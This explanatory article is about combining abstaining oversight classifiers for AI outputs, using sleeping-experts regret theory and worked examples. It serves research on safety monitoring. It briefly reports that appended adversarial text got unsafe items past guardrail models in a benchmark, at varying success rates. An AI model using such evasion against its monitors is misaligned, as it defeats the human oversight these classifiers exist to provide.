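# Combining AI oversight classifiers that can abstain: regret guarantees and the risks of abstention

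## What is an abstaining oversight classifier, and why combine several?

An oversight classifier is a model or a person that scores an AI system's outputs for some fault, such as harm or error. Companies that run language models place these classifiers between the model and its users, or between an AI agent and its tools, and block or review what they flag. Some classifiers can abstain, meaning they return no score for an output. A company that uses several of them needs a rule for combining whichever scores it receives into one verdict. The theory of "sleeping experts" provides such a rule. This theory is part of online learning, the study of algorithms that learn from a stream of data one item at a time, and it bounds how much worse the combined verdicts can be than those of a stated benchmark.

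Automated scoring of AI behaviour is already routine. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) calls AI monitors the main oversight of the agents that developers deploy internally.

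### A running case

Suppose a company runs an assistant that writes code, answers chemistry questions and drafts ordinary letters. Its outputs arrive one at a time, and each needs a verdict before it goes to the user. Three classifiers score the outputs: one for code security, one for dangerous chemistry, and one for harm in general. Each score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the output is harmful.

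A script for a web shop might get 0.85 from the code classifier and 0.30 from the general one, while the chemistry classifier abstains. An answer about a solvent might get 0.10 from the chemistry classifier and 0.60 from the general one, while the code classifier abstains. All three could score a script that controls the temperature of a chemical reactor, and all three could abstain on a poem in Basque. The combiner is the algorithm that turns the available scores into a single verdict.

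As an invented example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are harmful. The chemistry classifier scores 200 of the 1,000, so its coverage, the share of outputs it scores, is 20%. Those 200 include 20 harmful outputs. The classifier catches 16 of them, misses 4, and wrongly flags 6 harmless outputs. It makes 10 errors in 200, so its selective risk, the error rate on scored outputs only, is 5%.

Recall is the share of truly harmful outputs that the classifier catches, and it depends on which outputs are counted. The classifier caught 80% of the harmful outputs it scored (16 of 20) but only 32% of those in the stream (16 of 50). The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that a chemistry specialist is performing badly, since the 30 it didn't score may all have been code. But the company should judge the three classifiers together by the share of all 50 that they catch.

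Selective risk also tends to fall as coverage falls. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of classifiers that can abstain, describes a trade-off between prediction quality and the number of examples the model rejects. A classifier that stops scoring its hardest cases will usually have a lower selective risk, even if its scores on the remaining cases are unchanged. Researchers therefore often plot the two together, in what *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) calls an error-reject curve.

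If all three classifiers abstain, the company must still release the output, block it, or escalate it to a stronger model or a human reviewer. The option it chooses is called its default action. Lu's *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes the same three options for AI agents under test, where the controls allow a proposed action, block it, or pause it for human review.

Suppose 5% of outputs get no score and the assistant produces a million outputs a day. Escalating the unscored outputs sends 50,000 items a day to reviewers, releasing them sends the same 50,000 to users unchecked, and blocking them withholds them all, though most are presumably harmless. Escalation is worthwhile only if the stronger reviewer does better than the classifiers would on the outputs they abstained from scoring.

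### Two reasons to abstain

A classifier may abstain because it lacks competence or because it lacks confidence. The chemistry classifier may return no score for the web-shop script for the first reason, since its training data contained no code. It may return no score for a paragraph on mixing pool chemicals for the second reason, since the topic is within its field but the same words could help either a pool attendant or a poisoner. *Classification with Reject Option* calls the first kind "novelty rejection", which applies to inputs from regions with little or no training data, and the second "ambiguity rejection", which applies to inputs whose correct label is itself unclear.

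*Classification with Reject Option* traces a simple rule for handling lack of confidence to C.-K. Chow in 1957. Chow's rule is to abstain when the probability of error exceeds the loss from abstaining. To see why, let a wrong verdict have a loss of 1, a correct verdict 0, and an abstention *c*. Let *p* be the probability that the output is harmful. A verdict of "harmful" is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is 1 − *p*. A verdict of "harmless" has an expected loss of *p*. Abstaining has a loss of *c* whether or not the output is harmful. The best choice is the one with the lowest expected loss.

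*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the case *c* = 0.2. The classifier should then answer "harmful" when *p* is above 0.8, "harmless" when *p* is below 0.2, and abstain in between. At *p* = 0.7 it should abstain, because the better guess, "harmful", would be wrong 30% of the time, and 0.3 is more than 0.2. At *p* = 0.9 the chance of error is only 0.1, so it answers. If *c* is above 0.5, the classifier never abstains, because the better of two guesses is wrong at most half the time.

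Missing a harmful output is normally worse than flagging a harmless one, and the same comparison of expected costs can account for this. If a miss costs 10 and everything else stays the same, the verdict "harmless" has expected cost 10*p*, which is below 0.2 only when *p* is below 0.02. The classifier still flags when *p* is above 0.8, but it now abstains when *p* is between 0.02 and 0.8. A company that takes misses seriously will therefore see many abstentions, and its default action will decide those cases.

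Chow's rule can't detect a lack of competence, because it takes *p* as given. A chemistry classifier with no code in its training data may compute a 1% probability of harm for a malicious script, and under the rule it would confidently give the wrong answer. Competence needs a separate test, which could be a detector for unfamiliar inputs or a developer's decision to use the classifier only for chemistry. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* also covers techniques that combine several such tests, so that one model can abstain on both grounds.

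A classifier that is itself a language model may abstain on a third ground, conflict with human values. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention in language models as refusal to answer. In its framework, a system should fully refuse if the query is unanswerable, if the model's confidence in its response is too low, or if the query or the response conflicts with human values. Refusing on that last ground is sensible for a chatbot but awkward for an oversight classifier, because a safety-trained model that refuses to discuss nerve agents could return no score for exactly the output that the company most wants scored.

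Wen and colleagues also allow for partial abstention, such as an answer that expresses uncertainty. The mathematics of combining classifiers is simpler if each one either gives a score or gives none. Usually, this is done by having a classifier abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold.

### Why specialists exist

A company could avoid most of this by finding one classifier that is good at everything. The best evidence on whether such a classifier exists is *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compares 19 "guardrail models", the developers' term for classifiers that screen a language model's traffic. It covers eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation.

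Kang and colleagues collected more than 150 policy documents from these domains and extracted over 1,000 safety rules. They had language models with weak safety training write examples that break a given rule, then had each example rewritten into a harmless one on the same topic. The resulting dataset has more than 100,000 items, roughly balanced between safe and unsafe. Their main measure is the F1 score, scaled so that 100 is perfect. It combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful).

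Meta's Llama Guard 3 (8B) scores 81.6 on cybersecurity but only 13.8 on code generation, a seemingly similar field. Its recall on code is 7.5%, so it missed more than nine in ten of the unsafe items. IBM's Granite Guardian (3B) scores 90.4 on finance and 63.8 on code. Larger models aren't always better, since the smallest version of Llama Guard 3 (1B) has a higher average score than the 8B version. Performance was fairly even within a domain, however. For instance, models that did well on one kind of social media tended to do well on the others. This gives some support to treating a whole domain as the unit in which a classifier is competent.

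These figures show that weak spots are common, but they make a weaker case for specialists than the Llama Guard numbers do. Kang and colleagues divide the domains into twelve columns. Granite Guardian (3B) has the best F1 score in four of them and trails the leader by at most about seven points in the other eight. A company that cared only about average F1 might reasonably buy just that model.

Two further results count against stopping there. First, the best recall on code among all 19 models is only 56.1%, so a classifier dedicated to code could do much better. Second, some classifiers are much easier to attack than others. Kang and colleagues took unsafe items that five leading models had all flagged and appended text designed to get them past the classifier. On average, the attacks succeeded 92.8% of the time against Granite Guardian (5B), a larger model from the same family as the one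 above, but only 19.8% of the time against WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI. Yet WildGuard doesn't have the best F1 score in any of the twelve columns. The classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on ordinary traffic and the one that is hardest to fool may well be different models, and a company would like to have both.

These results are limited because the test items are synthetic, include user requests as well as longer conversations, and don't cover chemistry, so the chemistry classifier in the running case remains an assumption. The 19 models also gave a verdict on every item, so none of them abstained in the sense used here. Kang and colleagues write that the models favour "abstention", but they mean a reluctance to flag: on social media, average precision was 0.70 and average recall 0.48. When a classifier answers "harmless" on an item it isn't equipped to judge, the record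 looks like a clean check. If it abstains instead, the company can see the gap and fill it with another classifier or a default action.

The benchmark also gives some reason to doubt that Chow's rule would be easy to apply to these models. Kang and colleagues avoided measures that depend on a model's stated probability of harm, because several commercial guardrails don't reveal one and they saw no clear evidence that the probabilities obtainable from the others are accurate. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that a classifier only has to place *p* on the correct side of each threshold. With *c* = 0.2, it makes no difference whether the true value is 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above 0.8. But someone still has to check that when the classifier gives a probability above 0.8, the true probability is also above 0.8.

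### Prediction with expert advice

If different classifiers are good at different things, a majority vote is inadequate, since the two that can't judge an output could outvote the one that can. Classifiers can also agree and still be wrong. Lu recommends diverse supervisors because a single one may overlook consequences outside its expertise, but adds that several may rely on the same incorrect information or miss the same risk. The company needs a way to learn from results how much weight to give each classifier.

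Prediction with expert advice is the standard mathematical model of that problem. In each round, one per output, the experts (here the classifiers) give their scores, and the combiner weights these scores to form a verdict. The combiner then receives the correct label, for example from a reviewer. Each expert incurs a loss, which measures how wrong its score was, and the combiner incurs one for its verdict. The combiner then lowers the weights of the experts that did badly.

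One crude version halves the weight of any classifier that was wrong. If three classifiers start with weights of one third each and one errs, the weights become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 after rescaling to sum to 1. After a few more errors, that classifier has little influence, though it can regain weight if the others start to fail.

The measure of success is regret: the combiner's total loss minus the total loss of a stated benchmark on the same rounds. In the simplest case the benchmark is the single expert that turns out, with hindsight, to have been best. Over *T* rounds,

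$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t - \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_{t,i}$$

where $\ell_t$ is the combiner's loss in round *t* and $\ell_{t,i}$ is the loss of expert *i*. If the combiner loses 70 in total and the three experts lose 60, 90 and 120, the regret is 10. Good algorithms keep regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average gap to the best expert shrinks towards zero.

The theory is attractive for oversight because it assumes nothing about how the data arise. Most statistical guarantees assume that future examples will resemble past ones. Here the bound holds even though the outputs may drift as users ask for new things, or a hostile user may pick them one by one to cause trouble. This is possible because the bound is relative to the experts' performance, so a sequence that is hard for the combiner raises its regret only if some expert did better on it.

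The textbook version assumes that every expert gives a score in every round. In the running example, this assumption fails at the first web-shop script. A sleeping expert, or specialist, is a predictor that may abstain in any round and incurs no loss when it does. Allowing such experts changes both the algorithm and the benchmark.

### Two questions from AISI

This mathematics is relevant to two questions in *Learning Theory*, part of AISI's research agenda. Both concern scalable oversight, the problem of correctly rewarding an AI system for behaviour that people cannot efficiently judge for themselves.

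The first is whether a scalable oversight method can abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee bounded regret. AISI says it knows of no prior work on this question, and gives two reasons an overseer might abstain. An adversarial setting might influence the overseeing model, making it safer for that model not to engage. Or it may be preferable to evaluate only a few of many possible results. For the company with three classifiers, the question is whether the combiner can decline to judge some outputs and still perform close to a sensible benchmark overall.

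In the second question, the AI agent under oversight is the one that abstains. AISI asks for methods that let agents abstain on unsafe or low-confidence items while the overseer still learns as much as possible and the overall regret to the human stays bounded. It lists this as an established problem. Abstention may reduce risk, but it also removes the model's responses to challenging inputs from the training process. If the assistant declines every hard chemistry question, the chemistry classifier never gets a hard answer to score, so nobody learns how well it would have scored one.

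## How does the sleeping-experts method combine classifiers that stay silent?

Both of AISI's questions build on a simpler case, in which the classifiers may abstain but the combiner must always give an answer. Computer scientists solved that case in the 1990s.

The idea comes from a program that predicted how people would schedule their meetings. In *Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms*, Blum (1997) combined thousands of small rules, which Blum called specialists. Each was tied to a pair of conditions, such as the event being a meeting and the attendee being a graduate student. A specialist made a prediction only when both conditions held, and then predicted the most common outcome of the last five times they had held. Two years of one professor's calendar produced 59,731 specialists, but only 561 made a prediction on any one event.

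The program made each prediction by a weighted vote among those 561. It halved the weight of a specialist that was wrong, and multiplied by 1.5 the weight of one that was right when the vote was wrong. It correctly predicted 65% of the details of the professor's meetings (location, duration, start time and day), compared with 53% for the decision-tree system then in use. It still scored 63% when restricted to the smaller set of features that the decision-tree system used. When Blum fixed all the weights at 1 in this smaller version, the score fell to 52%, so the program's advantage depended on learning the weights.

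Blum also proved a limit on the program's mistakes, but only by assuming that some specialists never err and that at least one of those specialists makes a prediction every time. No company could assume this of its classifiers. In the same year, Freund, Schapire and colleagues dropped the assumption in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*.

### The game

Freund and colleagues describe the problem as a game between the combiner and an adversary. Each round has five steps:

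1. The adversary chooses which classifiers are awake.
2. The adversary chooses the score that each awake classifier gives.
3. The combiner sees these scores and gives its verdict, a number between 0 and 1.
4. The adversary chooses the correct label, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.
5. The combiner and each awake classifier incur a loss. Sleeping classifiers incur none.

The adversary represents the worst case, so a guarantee that holds against it also holds when classifiers abstain for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of competence or confidence. The combiner itself must give a verdict in every round, though a later section relaxes this requirement.

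The simplest version of the method uses log loss. A score *x* has a loss of −ln *x* if the output is harmful and −ln(1 − *x*) if it is harmless. For a harmful output, a score of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 and a score of 0.4 has a loss of 0.916. The loss grows without limit as the probability that the score gives to the correct label approaches zero.

Freund and colleagues compare the combiner with a fixed mixture of classifiers, counting in each round only those that are awake. In the simplest case, the mixture is a single classifier, and the comparison covers only the rounds in which it gave a score. The usual benchmark, the best single expert over all rounds, makes little sense here because there may be no classifier that was awake in every round.

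### The algorithm SBayes

Their algorithm for log loss, SBayes, adapts an older method that applies Bayes' rule to a set of experts who are always awake. Let $p_{t,i}$ be the weight of classifier *i* at the start of round *t*, $x_{t,i}$ its score, and $E_t$ the set of awake classifiers. The verdict is the weighted average of the awake scores:

$$\hat y_t = \frac{\sum_{i \in E_t} p_{t,i}\, x_{t,i}}{\sum_{i \in E_t} p_{t,i}}$$

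Once the correct label arrives, SBayes multiplies the weight of each awake classifier by $x_{t,i}/\hat y_t$ if the output was harmful, or by $(1-x_{t,i})/(1-\hat y_t)$ if it was harmless. It does not change the weights of sleeping classifiers.

A classifier thus gains weight if it gave the correct label a higher probability than the combined verdict did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. The awake classifiers' total weight stays the same, because the verdict is their own weighted average and the gains exactly offset the losses. (When only one classifier is awake, its weight therefore can't change.)

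Suppose the three classifiers in the running case each start with a weight of one third. In round 1, the assistant writes a malicious script. The code classifier gives it 0.9, the general classifier gives it 0.4, and the chemistry classifier abstains. The two awake classifiers have equal weight, so the verdict is the average of their scores, 0.65. A reviewer confirms that the script is harmful. The code classifier's weight becomes 0.333 × 0.9/0.65 = 0.462, and the general classifier's becomes 0.333 × 0.4/0.65 = 0.205. Together they still have two thirds of the weight, and the chemistry classifier keeps its third.

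In round 2 the assistant gives an answer about a toxic gas. The chemistry classifier gives it 0.8, the general classifier 0.6, and the code classifier abstains. The verdict is

$$\hat y_2 = \frac{0.333 \times 0.8 + 0.205 \times 0.6}{0.333 + 0.205} \approx 0.724.$$

This is above the plain average of 0.7, because the general classifier did badly in round 1 and now has less weight than the chemistry classifier. The answer again turns out to be harmful, and the weights change as follows:

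| | Code | General | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After round 1 | 0.462 | 0.205 | 0.333 |
| After round 2 | 0.462 | 0.170 | 0.368 |

It matters that SBayes doesn't fill in a score for a silent classifier. Suppose the company had counted the chemistry classifier's silence in round 1 as a score of 0, meaning "harmless". The verdict would have fallen from 0.65 to 0.43. Worse, the update would have multiplied the chemistry classifier's weight by zero, and no later success could have restored it. Counting silence as 0.5 would have done less damage, but it would still have cut the classifier's weight to 0.278 over a script outside its specialty.

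### Why the bound holds

The proof tracks how far the combiner's weights are from those of the benchmark mixture. Let *u* be any fixed set of weights on the *N* classifiers that sum to 1. Freund and colleagues measure the distance from *u* to the combiner's current weights by the relative entropy,

$$\mathrm{RE}(u \,\|\, p_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i \ln \frac{u_i}{p_{t,i}},$$

which is zero when the two sets of weights are identical and positive otherwise.

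Consider how this distance changes in one round. If the output is harmful, the weight of each awake classifier is multiplied by $x_{t,i}/\hat y_t$. The logarithm of that factor is $\ln x_{t,i} - \ln \hat y_t$, which is the combiner's loss $\ell_t$ minus the classifier's loss $\ell_{t,i}$. The same is true of a harmless output, with 1 − *x* in place of *x*. Sleeping classifiers contribute nothing, because their weights don't change. Hence

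$$\mathrm{RE}(u \,\|\, p_t) - \mathrm{RE}(u \,\|\, p_{t+1}) = \sum_{i \in E_t} u_i\,(\ell_t - \ell_{t,i}).$$

Whenever the combiner does worse than the awake part of the mixture, its weights move towards the mixture by a matching amount. Adding up all *T* rounds cancels every intermediate distance on the left and leaves only the first minus the last. Since the last can't be negative,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i \in E_t} u_i\,(\ell_t - \ell_{t,i}) \;\le\; \mathrm{RE}(u \,\|\, p_1).$$

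The combiner's excess loss can't exceed the initial distance between its weights and the weights it is compared against. This bound holds however the adversary chooses the scores, the labels and the set of awake classifiers.

To get the version for one classifier, put all of *u* on classifier *i*. The rounds in which *i* sleeps drop out. With equal starting weights the initial distance is ln *N*, which gives

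$$\sum_{t:\, i \in E_t} \ell_t \;\le\; \sum_{t:\, i \in E_t} \ell_{t,i} + \ln N.$$

For every classifier, the combiner's total log loss over the rounds in which that classifier was awake is at most ln *N* higher than the classifier's own loss over those rounds.

In the example, the code classifier was awake only in round 1. Its loss was 0.105 and the combiner's was −ln 0.65 = 0.431, a gap of 0.325, well below the limit of ln 3 = 1.099. The chemistry classifier was awake only in round 2, where the gap was 0.100. The general classifier was awake in both rounds, and its total loss was 1.427, which is 0.673 more than the combiner's 0.754.

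Each gap also equals the logarithm of the factor by which the classifier's weight changed. The code classifier's weight grew by a factor of 0.462/0.333 = 1.385, and the logarithm of 1.385 is 0.325, which matches its gap. No weight can exceed 1, so a weight that starts at one third can grow by at most a factor of three, and the gap can't exceed ln 3. This limit doesn't depend on the number of outputs, and it grows slowly with the number of classifiers, reaching only 4.6 for a hundred.

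### Specialists that take turns

A company with specialist classifiers for different fields may care more about the team's performance than about each one's. Suppose that exactly one of the code and chemistry classifiers is awake for each output, and that the benchmark is the total loss of whichever one was awake. The mixture *u* then puts weight ½ on each. Because half of *u* is awake in every round, the sum in the theorem counts each round's gap at half its size, so the bound on the full gap is twice the initial distance. That distance is ln(½ ÷ ⅓) = ln 1.5, which makes the bound 2 ln 1.5 = 0.811. In the two-round example, the combiner lost 0.754 and the pair lost 0.105 + 0.223 = 0.329, so the gap of 0.426 is within the bound.

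Adding the two single-classifier bounds would have given a much weaker limit of 2 ln 3 = 2.197. In general, when *k* of *N* specialists take turns in this way, the combiner's excess loss is at most *k* ln(*N*/*k*).

Freund and colleagues also apply this result to the case in which the best expert changes over time. They split each expert into many imaginary specialists, one for every possible period, each of which copies the expert during its period and sleeps otherwise. If one expert is best until March and another afterwards, that sequence can be represented by two specialists, one awake until March and the other awake afterwards. The excess loss grows with the number of rounds, but only by roughly 2 ln *T* for each period, and the combiner doesn't need to know in advance when or how often the best expert will change. The number of imaginary specialists is infinite, but Freund and colleagues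 show how to get the same verdicts while storing one weight per expert. For the company, this would cover a code classifier that was excellent until users took up a new programming language.

### Other losses

Log loss penalizes overconfidence heavily. If a classifier gives a harmful output a score of exactly 0, its loss is infinite and SBayes permanently cuts its weight to zero. Absolute loss is the distance between the score and the label, and it penalizes overconfidence less. For example, a score of 0.65 for a harmful output has a loss of 0.35. If the company blocks each output with a probability equal to the verdict, the verdict's absolute loss is the chance of a wrong decision, and the total loss is the expected number of wrong decisions.

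SBayes doesn't work for absolute loss, but Freund and colleagues show how to convert many algorithms for always-awake experts into algorithms for experts that can sleep. In each round, the converted algorithm rescales the awake classifiers' weights to sum to 1. It then runs the original algorithm on those classifiers as if no others existed, both to reach a verdict and to update the weights. Finally, it scales the new weights so that the awake group has the same total as before, and leaves the sleeping classifiers' weights unchanged.

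The recipe carries over the original algorithm's guarantee if its proof rests on an inequality of the form

$$\mathrm{RE}(u \,\|\, p_t) - \mathrm{RE}(u \,\|\, p_{t+1}) \;\ge\; a\,\ell_t - b\,\ell_{t,u},$$

where $\ell_{t,u}$ is the mixture's loss and *a* and *b* are positive constants. For log loss both constants are 1. Keeping the awake total fixed is essential here. It ensures that each awake weight changes by the same factor in the full set as in the rescaled group, so an inequality proved for the group still holds for the whole, multiplied by the awake share of *u*.

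For absolute loss the resulting algorithm, SAbs, has a learning rate η that the company must set beforehand. A higher η cuts the weights of poor classifiers faster. The constants are *b* = η and *a* = 2 ln(2/(1 + e^−η)), and for a single classifier on its own awake rounds the bound becomes

$$\sum_{t:\, i \in E_t} \ell_t \;\le\; \frac{\eta \sum_{t:\, i \in E_t} \ell_{t,i} + \ln N}{2 \ln \frac{2}{1+e^{-\eta}}}.$$

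With three classifiers and a learning rate of η = 1, the combiner's expected errors are at most 1.316 times the classifier's, plus 1.4. With η = 0.1, they are at most 1.026 times the classifier's, plus 11.3. The higher rate gives the lower limit if the code classifier would make 10 errors (14.6 against 21.5), but the higher limit if it would make 1,000 (1,318 against 1,037). The company has to choose a rate before it knows how many errors the classifier will make. SBayes avoids this problem because it has no learning rate to set.

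### A sleeping classifier as a copy of the combiner

Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, reach the same result in a different way. In their game, each expert may have its own loss function, which may change from round to round. An expert abstains when its loss function for that round is zero for every verdict and label. Under that function, neither the expert nor the combiner incurs any loss, so the round doesn't affect the comparison between them.

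*Sleeping Experts in On-line Prediction* (Kalnishkan, 2014), a set of lecture slides based on their work, has a more intuitive version in which a sleeping expert copies the combiner's verdict. The verdict then depends on a score that depends on the verdict, but the resulting equation has a simple solution. In round 1 of the example, the verdict *v* must satisfy *v* = (0.9 + 0.4 + *v*)/3, so *v* = 0.65, the average of the two awake scores. The sleeping chemistry classifier is credited with the same score of 0.65. It therefore did exactly as well as the combiner, and Bayes' rule leaves its weight at one third.

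Copying also gives a second proof of the bound. Every expert now has a score in every round, so the ordinary theorem for always-awake experts applies, and the combiner's total log loss exceeds each expert's by at most ln *N*. In the rounds when an expert was copying, its loss equals the combiner's and the two cancel, so the same bound holds over the rounds when the expert was awake. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) uses the same technique to combine weather forecasts.

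Kalnishkan points out that new experts can join at any time, because they can be treated as having been asleep until then. Suppose the company buys a law classifier after round 2. If that classifier had been present but asleep from the start, each of the four would have started with a weight of 0.25. The verdicts so far would have been the same, because they depend only on the relative weights of the awake classifiers. The company can therefore give the new classifier a weight of 0.25 and multiply the other three weights by 0.75. The bound for each classifier rises from ln 3 to ln 4, or 1.386.

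Chernov and Vovk's version of the guarantee covers every loss that is "mixable". For such a loss there is a number η, fixed by the loss function, such that the combiner can always find a verdict satisfying

$$e^{-\eta \ell_t} \;\ge\; \sum_{i \in E_t} q_{t,i}\, e^{-\eta \ell_{t,i}}$$

whichever label arrives, where the $q_{t,i}$ are the awake weights rescaled to sum to 1. The excess loss on a classifier's own awake rounds is then at most (ln *N*)/η. Log loss is mixable with η = 1, and here the method reduces to SBayes. Square loss, the squared distance between score and label, is mixable with η = 2, so the limit for three classifiers is 0.549. Absolute loss isn't mixable for any η, which is why its bound multiplies the classifier's loss by a factor above 1.

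Their more general theorem also lets the company judge different classifiers by different losses, as long as each loss is mixable and "proper", meaning that a forecaster minimises its expected loss by reporting its true probability. If the company judged the code classifier by log loss and the chemistry classifier by square loss, a single stream of verdicts would have a log loss at most ln 3 above the code classifier's and a square loss at most half of ln 3 above the chemistry classifier's. A weighted average no longer suffices, so in each round the combiner has to search for a verdict that keeps a combined measure of its excess losses from rising, whichever label follows.

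### When the labels come first

All of these guarantees assume that the combiner keeps learning from correct labels. In *Context-Sensitive Learning Methods for Text Categorization* (1999), Cohen and Singer used a sleeping-experts algorithm to sort newswire headlines by topic. The experts were phrases of up to four words, each awake only when its phrase appeared, and the topic "Ireland" alone had about 1.8 million of them. Cohen and Singer updated the weights on a training set and then froze them for the test, so, as they note, the assumptions behind the bound no longer held.

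The method still did well, averaging 80 errors per topic on about 52,000 test headlines, compared with 91 for Rocchio's algorithm, a standard method of the time. But the headlines came from one news agency, and nobody was choosing them to defeat the classifier. A company that trains a combiner and then freezes it would be relying on similarly favorable conditions.

Boosting is a natural alternative for a company that has an archive of labelled outputs and wants a fixed classifier. It builds an accurate classifier from many weak rules, adding them one at a time and giving more weight to the training examples that earlier rules got wrong. Schapire and Singer (1999), in *Improved Boosting Algorithms Using Confidence-rated Predictions*, allow each rule to answer +1 (say, harmful), −1 (harmless) or 0 (abstain), and they note the resemblance to Blum's specialists. The final classifier multiplies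 each rule's answer by that rule's voting strength, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total.

The voting strength depends on three quantities: the weight of the training examples that the rule gets right ($W_+$), the weight of those it gets wrong ($W_-$), and the weight of those it abstains on ($W_0$). Schapire and Singer show that the best strength is

$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{W_+}{W_-}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad Z = W_0 + 2\sqrt{W_+ W_-}.$$

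The final classifier's error rate on the training set is at most the product of the rules' *Z* values, so a good rule has a low *Z*.

Suppose a chemistry rule abstains on 80% of the examples by weight, is right on 18% and is wrong on 2%, which gives it a *Z* of 0.92. A general rule that always answers and is right on 60% has a *Z* of 0.98. The chemistry rule is the better addition despite its abstentions, because its *Z* is lower. After adding it, the algorithm raises the share of weight on the examples the rule skipped from 80% to 87%, which directs the search for the next rule towards them.

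This guarantee covers only the training set. Any guarantee about future outputs requires further statistical assumptions, which SBayes doesn't need as long as it keeps receiving labels. But boosting has the same problem of how to count abstentions. The original AdaBoost, the boosting algorithm that Schapire and Singer set out to improve, in effect treats each abstention as half right and half wrong. It would give the chemistry rule a voting strength of 0.16, while Schapire and Singer's formula gives 1.10.

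## What does the regret bound promise, and what does it leave out?

SBayes and related algorithms guarantee that the combiner does almost as well as each classifier on the outputs that classifier scored. But a combiner can meet this guarantee and still follow the wrong classifier on a whole class of outputs.

### Three benchmarks

Suppose the assistant produces 100 scripts, 100 chemistry answers and 100 letters. The code classifier scores only the scripts, the chemistry classifier scores only the chemistry answers, and the general classifier scores all 300 outputs. To keep the arithmetic simple, each classifier labels the outputs it scores "harmful" or "harmless", and the table shows how many errors each one makes.

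| | Scripts | Chemistry answers | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 5 | asleep | asleep |
| Chemistry | asleep | 10 | asleep |
| General | 20 | 5 | 8 |

If the combiner is compared with each classifier on the rounds when that classifier was awake, it should make at most about 5 errors on the scripts, 10 on the chemistry answers and 33 on all 300 outputs. A combiner that always follows the specialist, and uses the general classifier only for letters, makes 5 + 10 + 8 = 23 errors and has no regret against any of the three. But the general classifier was better at chemistry than the chemistry classifier, and following it there would have reduced the total to 18 errors. The benchmark doesn't show this, because it adds the general classifier's few errors on chemistry to its many errors on scripts.

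Kleinberg, Niculescu-Mizil and Sharma (2010), in *Regret bounds for sleeping experts and bandits*, propose a ranking as the benchmark instead. The company puts its classifiers in a fixed order, and the highest-ranked awake classifier decides each output. The idea comes from a thought experiment: if every classifier had a fixed and known error rate, the obvious policy would be to sort them by error rate and use the best one available. Let σ be a ranking and $\sigma(E_t)$ the classifier that it picks from the awake set $E_t$. The regret is then

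$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t - \min_\sigma \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_{t,\sigma(E_t)}.$$

In the example, the best ranking is code, general, chemistry, with 5 + 5 + 8 = 18 errors. The combiner that made 23 errors therefore has a regret of 5.

The third benchmark is the best fixed mixture from the previous section. Its loss in each round is the average of the awake classifiers' losses, using their mixture weights rescaled to sum to 1. In this example, equal weights give 12.5 + 7.5 + 8 = 28 errors. Weights of 0.99 for code, 0.0099 for general and 0.0001 for chemistry give 18.2, and more extreme weights can bring the total arbitrarily close to 18.

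Bergam, Özcan and Hsu (2022), in *Second-Order Bounds for Sleeping Experts*, argue that the best mixture always matches the best ranking in this way. Their proof turns a mixture into a lottery over rankings. Draw the classifiers one at a time without replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and rank them in that order. The chance that a given awake classifier comes out on top of the other awake ones is exactly its rescaled weight in the mixture. The mixture's loss is therefore the average loss of these random rankings, and at least one ranking must do as well as the average. (The report's conclusion still calls the result a conjecture, but the argument is short and looks sound.)

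The equivalence depends on averaging losses. Freund and colleagues also consider a mixture that averages the scores and then computes one loss from the result, which can beat every ranking. Suppose one classifier scores two harmful outputs 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.1 and 0.9. Any ranking uses the same classifier for both outputs, so its total log loss is 2.41. Averaging the scores gives 0.5 for each output and a total log loss of 1.39.

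Kleinberg and colleagues explain why the previous section's theorem covers mixtures but not rankings. The theorem multiplies the combiner's excess loss in each round by the awake share of the mixture. With the extreme weights above, that share is almost 1 for a script but 0.01 for a chemistry answer, so an extra error on chemistry counts a hundredth as much as an extra error on code. In the limit, the theorem covers only the rounds in which the top-ranked classifier is awake.

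### The cost of competing with rankings

Three classifiers have only six rankings, so a company can treat each ranking as an expert that never abstains. Kleinberg and colleagues show that this method's regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T N \ln N}$ for *N* classifiers, and that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. But 20 classifiers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings, far too many to track.

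*Learning Hurdles for Sleeping Experts* (Kanade and Steinke, 2012) gives strong evidence that no efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time is polynomial in the number of classifiers, can have regret against the best ranking that grows more slowly than *T*. Such an algorithm would also solve a famous problem in learning theory, which Leslie Valiant posed in 1984 and which was still open when the paper was written. The problem is to learn, from labelled examples, any rule that consists of "ands" joined by "ors", such as "flag the output if it names a toxin and gives a dose, or names an explosive and describes a detonator".

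The construction is easy to apply to oversight. Suppose each output is described by a list of yes-or-no features. Each feature has two classifiers, one awake only when the feature is present and the other only when it is absent, and both always answer "harmful". One more classifier is always awake and always answers "harmless". A ranking of these classifiers flags an output exactly when some awake classifier ranks above the "harmless" one. Each ranking is therefore a rule of the form "flag if any of these conditions holds", and competing with the best ranking means learning the best such rule from data that may not fit any rule perfectly. Earlier work had shown that this is at least as hard as Valiant's problem. Since each classifier always gives the same answer, all the difficulty comes from which classifiers are awake on each output.

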